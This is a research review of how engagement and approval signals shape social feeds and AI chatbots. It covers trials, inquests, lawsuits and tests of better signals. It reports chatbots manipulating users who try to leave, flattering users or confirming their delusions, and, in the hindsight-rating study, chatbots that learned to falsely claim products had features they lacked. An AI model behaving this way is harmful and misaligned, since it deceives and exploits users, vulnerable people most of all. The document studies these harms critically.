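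To test the effect of such replies, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion named Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. Those who stayed received a small payment for the extra time, but didn't know this in advance. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange from a fictional app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

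| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
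| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative answers kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline claim that they increased engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages. The largest increase in time was 82 seconds.

Enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement. In a further experiment, 1,160 people chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes, and the hint that there was more to say again kept them talking. The hint raised their curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while their expected enjoyment of continuing stayed at about 57. The length of the earlier chat made no difference.

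In the first experiment, people who felt angrier at Jessie's answer tended to write more but did not stay longer, perhaps because they wrote back briefly to object. The researchers assigned the replies at random but not the emotions, so the evidence that curiosity and anger caused the extra engagement is weaker than the evidence that the replies did.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative answer. Three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent replied politely. When Jessie role-played grabbing one person's arm, that person offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". Some may have stayed out of courtesy, or because they thought replying was part of the task.

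This is the closest chatbot counterpart to lingering on a video without liking it. A system that counts time will record both as success. But a feed may have misread why a distressed person watched one video about self-harm when it shows them another, whereas Jessie's reply created the reason to stay. A chatbot's log also contains better evidence of what the person wants, since "I'm leaving now" is easy to recognise. The company could choose not to count anything after that message as a good sign.

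Measuring return visits might discourage the crudest tactics. People who read the begging and grabbing replies were much more inclined to stop using the app, but hinting at something more to say had no detectable effect on that inclination. A company that selected for both longer sessions and more return visits could therefore keep the hint, which was the most effective hook, and drop the tactics that people find offensive. However, the experiment measured intentions after only one exchange, and people might tire of a hook they saw every day. De Freitas (2026), in an abstract for a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that curiosity does less to keep people in a conversation when they suspect manipulation.

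### Four weeks with ChatGPT

A single conversation cannot show whether someone grows dependent on a chatbot, so OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a 28-day trial with 981 participants, alongside a study of how people used ChatGPT in ordinary life. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial. Four of the paper's 11 authors worked at OpenAI.

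Participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (including distress at being separated from it) and compulsive use with bad consequences ("problematic use").

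People used the engaging voice the most, for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The engaging voice didn't lead to worse outcomes on average, as the middle column of the next table shows. The last column gives the results for people who chose to use the chatbot for longer, whichever version they had. All the figures are regression estimates on scales of four to six points, so the differences are small.

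| Outcome after four weeks | Engaging voice compared with text, at equal daily use | Association with more daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | +0.03 (not statistically clear) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The middle column comes from random assignment, but Fang and colleagues adjusted for daily use, which the voice affected. If an engaging voice makes people more dependent by keeping them talking for longer, comparing people with equal daily use would hide that effect. Comparing the groups as assigned, without this adjustment, would have shown what happens when a company gives people this voice, which is the more practical question.

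The often repeated finding that heavy users fare worse comes from the last column. The researchers write that long daily conversations "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes", but they didn't assign anyone to use ChatGPT more, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week could become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more without either causing the other. Heavy use may still do harm, but the trial does not establish whether it does.

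Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since everyone in the trial used a chatbot.

The parallel study shows why averages might miss the people of most concern. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They found that a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. In a joint summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab report that among heavy users of the voice mode, those who had many such exchanges were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. They warn that effects on this group may not be noticeable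 in platform-wide averages. The usage data and survey describe who uses ChatGPT emotionally, but not how that use affects them.

### Liking fades while attachment grows

The University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a larger trial of chatbots that try to befriend their users (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). A sample of 2,028 UK adults matched to the census talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to one only once and answered the final questions a month later.

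The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, through personality, humour, simulated emotion, stories about itself and signs of personal interest. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it writes. A multiplier, λ, set the strength:

- steered activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

Llama-3.1-70B was warmest at λ = 1, behaved normally at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. Adjusting λ gave Kirk and colleagues finer control than a written instruction, and participants could not override the setting through conversation. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations.

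People liked the relationship-seeking versions more than the ones that avoided a relationship, but the advantage shrank with use. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, as people had come to like those versions less and the others more. Ratings of helpfulness differed by only 0.2 points over the month (95 per cent interval −1.9 to 2.3).

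A company that collected ratings from people's first conversations would therefore reward friendliness far more than their later opinions justified. In this trial, asking whether a reply was helpful rather than engaging would have given friendliness almost no advantage. Asking about helpfulness might not remove the advantage of flattery, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering replies as better in quality too.

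Averaged over the month, the friendlier versions raised people's sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, by 6 points and their sense that the chatbot understood them by 10. The sadness grew from week to week, slightly faster with the friendlier versions, while the sense of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" that persists as "liking" fades, a pattern that researchers have studied in addiction.

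The evidence that attachment was higher on average is stronger than the evidence that it grew. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it could partly reflect ordinary regret at the end of a routine. The difference in growth between the friendlier and colder versions was also only just statistically significant.

Users' liking and attachment both peaked when the chatbot was moderately friendly and fell when it became more intense. On the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already mildly relationship-seeking, equivalent to a λ of 0.28. Maximising ratings could therefore produce a companion to which users become almost as attached as possible, though it would not produce the most extreme one.

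Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. This partly conflicts with earlier work cited by De Freitas and colleagues, in which AI companions eased loneliness because people felt heard. In part of that work, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The relief may be real but brief, or it may depend on how lonely people are at the start.

The results of the two four-week trials also seem to conflict on personal conversations, but the trials used different comparison groups and measures. Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversations increased reliance on the chatbot by 9 points out of 100 compared with debating policy. Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence after personal conversations than after open-ended ones, which could also include people's problems. Kirk's measure of reliance also covered acting on the chatbot's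 advice, which a person can do without being emotionally dependent on it.

### What healthy volunteers can show about people in crisis

Most participants in these trials were not in crisis. Cheng and colleagues avoided studying serious conflicts to spare participants distress. In the MIT trial, average emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 72 per cent of participants had never used a companion chatbot. The trial excluded anyone who reported being under 18. Its participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

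The trials were also too small to detect serious harm in a rare group. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a trial of 981 people would include one or two such users, and a trial of 2,028 would include about three.

A larger minority could be nearly as hard to detect. Suppose 2 per cent of people in the MIT trial were vulnerable, which would be six or seven in each of the text and voice conditions. If one voice raised their emotional dependence by one point out of five and had no effect on anyone else, the average for that voice would rise by 0.02. Fang and colleagues found a difference more than five times as large between the engaging voice and text.

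People in crisis probably share the common taste for agreement, and they may have fewer friends to offer a second opinion. The size of the effects measured in the trials is much harder to generalise to them. One more agreeable reply may barely change someone who is already sure that relatives are plotting against them, or it may give them the confirmation they needed to act. An isolated person may also gain more than most from a sympathetic conversation.

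Researchers cannot ethically assign someone in crisis to a chatbot that encourages a delusion. With clinical supervision, they could recruit people with milder depression or heavy users of companion apps, and compare a current product with a more cautious version. Nobody would then receive a chatbot expected to be worse than the one they already used.

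## Inquests, lawsuits and reported harms

The randomised trials avoided people in crisis, so evidence about the most serious harms comes from individual cases that reached a coroner, a court or a newspaper. These cases are not equally strong evidence, because an allegation is one side's claim, a finding is what a coroner or jury concluded after hearing evidence, and a settlement ends a dispute, usually without deciding who was right.

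Four questions apply to each case. What did the feed or chatbot do? Does any document show that watch time, approval or return visits led it to behave that way? What else could explain the behaviour? How does the company respond?

### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, took her own life in November 2017. An inquest in England establishes how someone died but cannot decide civil or criminal liability. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, which he sent to the government and the platforms, Walker wrote that this material had probably harmed her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

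Walker also says that the platforms' algorithms sometimes produced "binge periods" of images, clips and text, some of which Molly had not requested. Some of this material romanticised self-harm or discouraged young people from talking to anyone who might help.

Instagram's records covered the last six months of her life, when she saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts. Of these, 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, according to *Molly’s Inquest*, an account by her family's charity, the Molly Rose Foundation. That is about 13 per cent, or 11 posts a day, though the daily average could hide the binges that worried the coroner. The 13 per cent share also shows that a feed needn't be almost entirely bleak, as some of the test accounts' feeds were, to harm someone.

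The evidence about recommendations is weaker. Campaign Asia reports that police who examined Molly's phone found Instagram had recommended 476 accounts to her, 34 of which (7 per cent) had sad or depressive content. The evidence is clearer for Pinterest, which sent her emails with titles such as "10 depression pins you might like", according to The Independent's *Molly Russell*. She had saved 469 images to a board of mostly negative material and 155 to a more hopeful one, so Pinterest was offering her more of what she had already saved.

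None of these figures measures watch time. Sky News' *The digital trail that sheds light on final months* (2022) explains that Instagram could supply only the posts Molly had interacted with, not everything she had viewed. The inquest therefore supports the claim that algorithms showed a depressed girl more depressing material, but not the claim that they did so because she spent a long time looking at similar posts.

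The likes and saves can also be misread, even though they are deliberate signals, like a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply, and people often trust them more than watch time. A girl who saves a post about despair may mean that it describes how she feels. A system that treats the save as a request for more such posts makes the same mistake as one that relies on watch time.

Sky News asks whether Molly's online activity reflected her distress or caused it. Walker's conclusion allows for both, since he found that she was already ill and that the material made her worse. The inquest also exposed failures that had little to do with ranking. The platforms did not check users' ages at sign-up, and some posts that broke Instagram's rules stayed up.

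Judson Hoffman, a Pinterest executive, admitted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it. Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, apologised for the posts that broke the rules but argued that it was "safe for people to be able to express themselves", and that such posts were often a cry for help. She may be right about the people who write the posts, but that doesn't settle whether an algorithm should collect them for a depressed 14-year-old.

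### Trials and settlements over feeds

A US law known as Section 230 protects internet companies from liability for what other people post, so lawyers for young users have mostly attacked the apps' design rather than the content they show. That approach produced its first jury verdict on 25 March 2026, in favour of a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M.

She testified that as a child she had spent whole days on social media and felt a "rush" from likes and notifications, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and running their platforms, that their negligence had harmed her, and that they had failed to warn users of risks they knew about. It awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70 per cent. The jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous.

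Both companies said the verdict was wrong. Meta argued that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google, which owns YouTube, said YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. By July both had appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

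Most of the other leading cases ended without a verdict. The outcomes below come from The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) and *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

| Who sued | Defendants | Outcome by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. | Meta, YouTube | Jury finding of negligence, under appeal |
| K.G.M. | Snap, TikTok | Settled before trial |
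| R.K.C. | Snap, TikTok, YouTube | Settled before trial |
| R.K.C. | Meta | Plaintiff withdrew the claims without a settlement |
| S.J. and K.D.B. | Meta, Snap, TikTok, YouTube | Settled before opening statements |
| First school district chosen for trial | All the companies it sued | Settled |
| Nearly every US state and territory | Meta | Settled in August 2026 |

Meta's settlement with the states is by far the largest. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gives the sum as $17 billion and the number of states as 47. Later reports include more jurisdictions and give the sum as either up to $18 billion or more than $18 billion. Of that money, $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers.

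New Mexico relied on a different theory. In March a jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026), a court in the state has also ordered Meta to pay $942 million and make its platform safer, after the state accused it of enabling sexual exploitation and harm to young people's mental health. The $25 billion penalty in the headline concerns misleading statements about privacy, not what feeds show distressed people.

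The K.G.M. verdict is the strongest legal finding against the feeds' designers, but it does not single out ranking by watch time. The plaintiffs in these cases blame several features, including autoplay and endless scrolling, and a person can use an app compulsively whatever it shows her. A jury can therefore find a design addictive without finding that the feed counted distress as interest. Section 230 makes the question of distress less likely to reach a jury, because that question concerns which posts people saw.

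Settlements provide even less information. People close to Meta told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the company settled with one of the plaintiffs for business reasons. AFP also notes that settling before a trial limits legal costs, spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents private. Those documents might have shown how the companies weighed watch time against other signals.

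### Garcia and Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them created by other users. In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide. That October his mother, Megan Garcia of Florida, sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google, over his death.

Garcia alleged that Sewell had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with one of the app's characters. She also alleged that the relationship led him to withdraw from his family and that the platform did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Garcia later told Congress that the chatbot had presented itself as a romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist (CBS News, *AI company, Google settle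 lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*).

These allegations describe a chatbot that encouraged attachment, but they include no document showing that Character.AI had trained it on ratings or return visits. Role-play could explain much of the same behaviour, and weak safeguards could explain the rest. A language model given the character of a devoted girlfriend can play that part without being trained on ratings, and it may stay in character when a frightened boy needs it to stop.

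In January 2026 all the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others, from New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and Character.AI declined to comment. No court had decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. Character.AI had announced new safety features for teenagers in December 2024, and in autumn 2025 it said it would stop under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its characters.

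On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced that it had entered bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A new owner might acquire the records that would show how the company trained its models, but would have little reason to publish them.

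### Raine and OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco court that August. They allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, then confided in it about suicide for months, and that it validated his despair, drew him away from his family and gave him harmful information. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened.

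OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 April, 13 days after Adam died. People sometimes cite his death as a result of that update, but it cannot be evidence about the update or about the thumbs-based reward that OpenAI says was new in it.

It could still be evidence about earlier versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had reportedly trained on users' choices between replies. The late-March version, which Altman said was also too flattering, was available in the last two weeks of Adam's life. A general tendency to please users makes a connection plausible, but no published document links either fact to the replies Adam received.

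In an amended complaint, the family alleges that OpenAI twice relaxed its written rules on self-harm in the year before Adam died, replacing an instruction to refuse with one to keep the conversation going. If that is right, some of the behaviour may have come from a rule that people wrote rather than a habit the model learned from ratings. The family's lawyers link the change to a desire for engagement, which would make engagement a business motive for the rule rather than a training signal.

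Long conversations are a third possibility. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. A chatbot might recommend a helpline at the first mention of suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later. A bleak conversation could also make later replies bleaker, much as Meta's chatbots picked up emojis from earlier turns.

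OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the suit, the company says that he had thought about suicide for years beforehand, that he got around ChatGPT's safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those referrals show that the safeguards often worked, but not what ChatGPT's other replies contained. The case appears to have had no verdict or settlement by late 2026, so the parents' claims remain allegations.

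### Later suits against OpenAI

Two of the later suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The representative of his estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not delusional and that people he knew, including his mother, were trying to kill him. Adams's estate has sued separately, alleging that ChatGPT convinced him he was a warrior with a divine purpose.

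Of all the suits, these describe behaviour closest to what approval training might produce. A man with paranoid beliefs seeks confirmation, receives it, and returns with stronger beliefs. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found the same pattern in some conversations with Claude. But Yao and colleagues found that a model can defer to a claim in a prompt before any training on ratings, so agreement with a delusion does not prove that approval training caused it.

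The courts have not yet weighed those explanations. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had argued that the two estates were improperly using parallel courts to recover twice for the same events. The judge held that the cases differed enough for both to continue, since what led to Adams's death was not necessarily what led to Soelberg's. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death. The state court has combined the suit by Adams's estate with a dozen others against OpenAI.

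In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco. One is from the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide in April 2026. They allege that over three months ChatGPT led him from questions about Stoic philosophy to nihilism, although it had his age, and that OpenAI alerted nobody when he asked on 30 March about ending his life. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) sets out their account.

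OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT by 30 March. If the parents are right about that exchange, it involved a newer model, so the problem was not confined to the version best known for flattery. Their main complaint is that OpenAI could have identified a dangerous conversation and did not step in. This complaint is about safeguards and would hold even if ratings had never influenced the model.

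Plaintiffs in two other suits also blame ChatGPT's design. A mother alleges that the design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that a lack of safeguards let the chatbot deepen his delusions and encourage him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. "Design" in such claims can cover training rewards, personality, memory and missing warnings, so a verdict against OpenAI might not show which of them mattered.

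### Replika's withdrawn features

People can also suffer when a company makes a chatbot less intimate. In February 2023 Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, abruptly removed erotic role-play. The chatbots began to refuse advances they had accepted. On Reddit, many users described grief and rejection and said their partner's personality had vanished overnight. The forum's moderators posted links to suicide-prevention resources.

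The immediate cause of the distress in this case is in little doubt, because a great many people reported the same change at the same time. Their distress is good evidence that some users had become strongly attached, but it does little to show that rewards for approval or return visits had created the attachment. Luka offered Replika as a friend or partner from the start, and lonely people may have arrived ready to form a bond.

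Days before the complaints spread, Italy's data protection authority had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder, said she had never meant the app for erotic use but later acknowledged that the sudden change had hurt many people. In March 2023 the company restored the old version for users who had joined before February.

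Before the update, anyone measuring satisfaction by return visits would have counted these users among Replika's most satisfied customers. How much they depended on the chatbot became obvious only when Luka took something away. The same thing happened on a larger scale when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. A company that finds it has trained a chatbot to be harmfully warm may therefore hurt some users by removing that warmth and others by keeping it.

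### From single cases to rates and causes

Hill and Valentino-DeVries assembled the largest collection of cases involving a single chatbot, covering nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. Reporters traced these cases, which makes them stronger evidence than online rumours, but they do not establish that ChatGPT caused the crises. Some may also be the subject of lawsuits, so adding the three deaths the newspaper reported to those in the suits could count the same person twice.

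A death is more likely to reach a reporter than a crisis from which someone recovered, so three deaths in 50 cases does not mean that 6 per cent of such crises are fatal. The true number of cases may also be higher than 50, because a case comes to light only if someone reads the conversation and then contacts a journalist or a lawyer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's estimates of how often risky conversations occur are flawed but a better guide to scale.

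With so many users, some suicides would also follow conversations with a chatbot by coincidence. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, and that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are typical. About 80,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some would have told it how they felt, and their families would find those conversations. If ChatGPT raised the number by 1 per cent, it would cause 800 more deaths, but no family could tell from the timing alone whether their relative's death was one of them. Timing alone also couldn't identify any people whose lives it saved.

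In a single case, a transcript can show what timing can't, such as whether a chatbot confirmed a delusion, urged secrecy or ignored a plea for help, and in what order. One authentic transcript containing such a reply can refute a claim that safeguards always prevent them, and it gives researchers something specific to test. A chatbot's log normally contains both sides of the conversation, but feeds rarely leave a comparable record. Instagram could not show the inquest everything Molly had seen.

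To blame a training signal, though, a plaintiff would have to show first that the company trained or selected the model on approval or return visits, second that doing so made the model more validating, third that the extra validation appeared in this person's conversation, and fourth that it changed what the person did. OpenAI's posts support the first claim for the April 2025 update, and the experiments with simulated users make the second plausible. Transcripts can help with the third, but they can't separate the effect of ratings from that of role-play, written rules or a long conversation. Judging the fourth requires knowing what else was happening in the person's life.

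A company could test the third claim directly. It could take the conversation up to just before the chatbot's dangerous reply and have two versions of the model continue it many times, one trained with the approval reward and one without. If the first version gave the dangerous reply in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 5 per cent, the reward would be a likely cause. If both gave it in 30 per cent, the cause would lie elsewhere. Only the company has the models this test needs, so outsiders would probably see the results only if a case went far enough for a court to order their disclosure.

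## Tests of better signals and safeguards

When a signal misleads, a company can train on a better one or keep the old one and add checks for harm. Social media platforms have done both the longest, and some of their tests show how much a change reduces usage.

### Ranking by what people say they want

People linger for many reasons, so a platform could ask them what they want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried this with 806 Twitter users. Twitter's ranking at the time used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether a person would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

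For each participant, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see others like it. The researchers then built a third feed from each person's ten highest-rated tweets.

Overall, people liked Twitter's selection slightly more than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's selection also contained more anger, by 0.47. The feed built from people's own answers contained less anger, sadness and partisanship than Twitter's.

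However, the new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about as common. People had chosen tweets they agreed with, and a chatbot trained on similar ratings could learn to agree with its users. Milli and colleagues largely avoided this problem in a variant that broke ties between equally rated tweets by favouring those less hostile to the other side, though this preference came from the researchers rather than the users.

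Asking people helps with the first shared feature, that a signal can have several causes, but some of those causes can still mislead. A depressed teenager may say yes to posts about despair, just as Molly Russell saved such posts. The experiment also can't show how much Twitter would lose by running such a feed, because nobody used one. The researchers re-ranked about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement.

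### What platforms lose and gain

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives figures on cost. The review grew out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, and several authors worked at LinkedIn or Pinterest. Much of the evidence comes from companies' internal documents.

People use platforms less when engagement ranking is removed. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Over the next three months, those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. Twitter users in a long-running group with chronological feeds saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day.

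Smaller changes that favour quality can reduce use at first but increase it later. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen. Facebook removed some measures of quality from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

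Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In both cases, a test that short would probably have favoured the version that reduced long-run usage. Longer tests address the fourth shared feature, a signal that arrives before the harm, but only if the harm eventually drives people away, so they would not reveal dependence.

Five of the seven platforms also survey users about individual posts, for example by asking whether a post was worth their time. The platforms then train a model on the answers to predict how other users would respond. Because the platforms choose whom to ask at random, the answers don't over-represent people who like to leave ratings. The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation.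 Even so, when Facebook used such predictions to rank political posts in a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

"Not interested" buttons offer a clearer signal than skipping, but most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Facebook used the rare clicks on the X in the corner of a post to train a model to predict dislike, and added the predictions to its ranking. "Worth your time" scores rose by 3.3 per cent, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

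That test shows that negative feedback can improve ranking in general, but it doesn't show that pressing the button clears unwanted videos from that user's feed. A distressed person would also have to find the button and choose to use it. Defaults reach far more people. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72 per cent of users hid like counts when they had to choose the setting, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default.

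None of these changes reliably protects a minority. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an average change of 1 per cent may be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of users, and that diet videos could harm someone with an eating disorder while leaving most viewers unaffected. They cite research on YouTube's recommender by Singh and colleagues, who aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5 per cent of users most exposed to it, rather than the average across all users. This approach directly addresses the second shared feature.

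General wellbeing is a poor target for such tests because ranking changes usually move it by less than 0.05 standard deviations. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". Reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers is easier than making users happier.

### Rating advice after learning the outcome

A chatbot's user may approve of advice before discovering that it was bad. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether a later rating would help. Their method, hindsight simulation, avoids waiting for real consequences by having a language model simulate them:

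1. A chatbot advises a simulated customer who wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the price and features of three products, but the customer has to ask.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A separate simulation shows what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K.
4. The customer compares two such episodes and says which service was better. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give the preferred kind of advice.

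For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on judgements that customers made before the third step. They scored the real benefit to the customer as follows:

- buying nothing: 0
- buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement: −1
- buying a product that does: lowest price of any suitable product ÷ price paid

A customer who pays $500 when a suitable product costs $400 therefore scores 0.8.

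Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features the products lacked. User satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to users fell below zero. When chatbots were trained on hindsight ratings instead, both rose.

The researchers then tested the trained chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after the buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

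| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between these chatbots, and the tiny gap favoured the misleading one.

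The method also counters the third shared feature, in which a system's output shapes the signal it receives. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by making the customer too hopeful. It can't change the simulated outcome that way, because the simulator can work without seeing the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator need not be fully accurate, since its errors don't depend on what the chatbot promised.

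This approach suits shopping because a television's resolution is a definite fact, but a simulator would have to guess whether leaving a job or confronting a relative will turn out well. Later ratings also help only if people recognise the mistake. Many Claude users who had adopted false beliefs during a conversation still approved of it.

The benefit may not extend far beyond shopping either. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the hindsight version 0.667. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with complicated, long-term consequences will need more adaptable simulations.

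### OpenAI's October 2025 changes

OpenAI tried to improve how its chatbot responds to users in distress, regardless of how they might rate the response. On 3 October 2025 it updated GPT-5, the default ChatGPT model at the time, after working with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal answers and others rated replies. Around the same time, the company widened access to crisis hotlines, redirected sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

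OpenAI reports three kinds of evidence that replies improved:

| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in real use, OpenAI's estimate | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Automated score before and after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

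The automated scores deserve the least weight, although they look the most impressive. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models did the grading and that the company built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. The older, August version of GPT-5 was therefore bound to score poorly. It scored only 27 per cent on this test, although OpenAI had earlier said that GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies.

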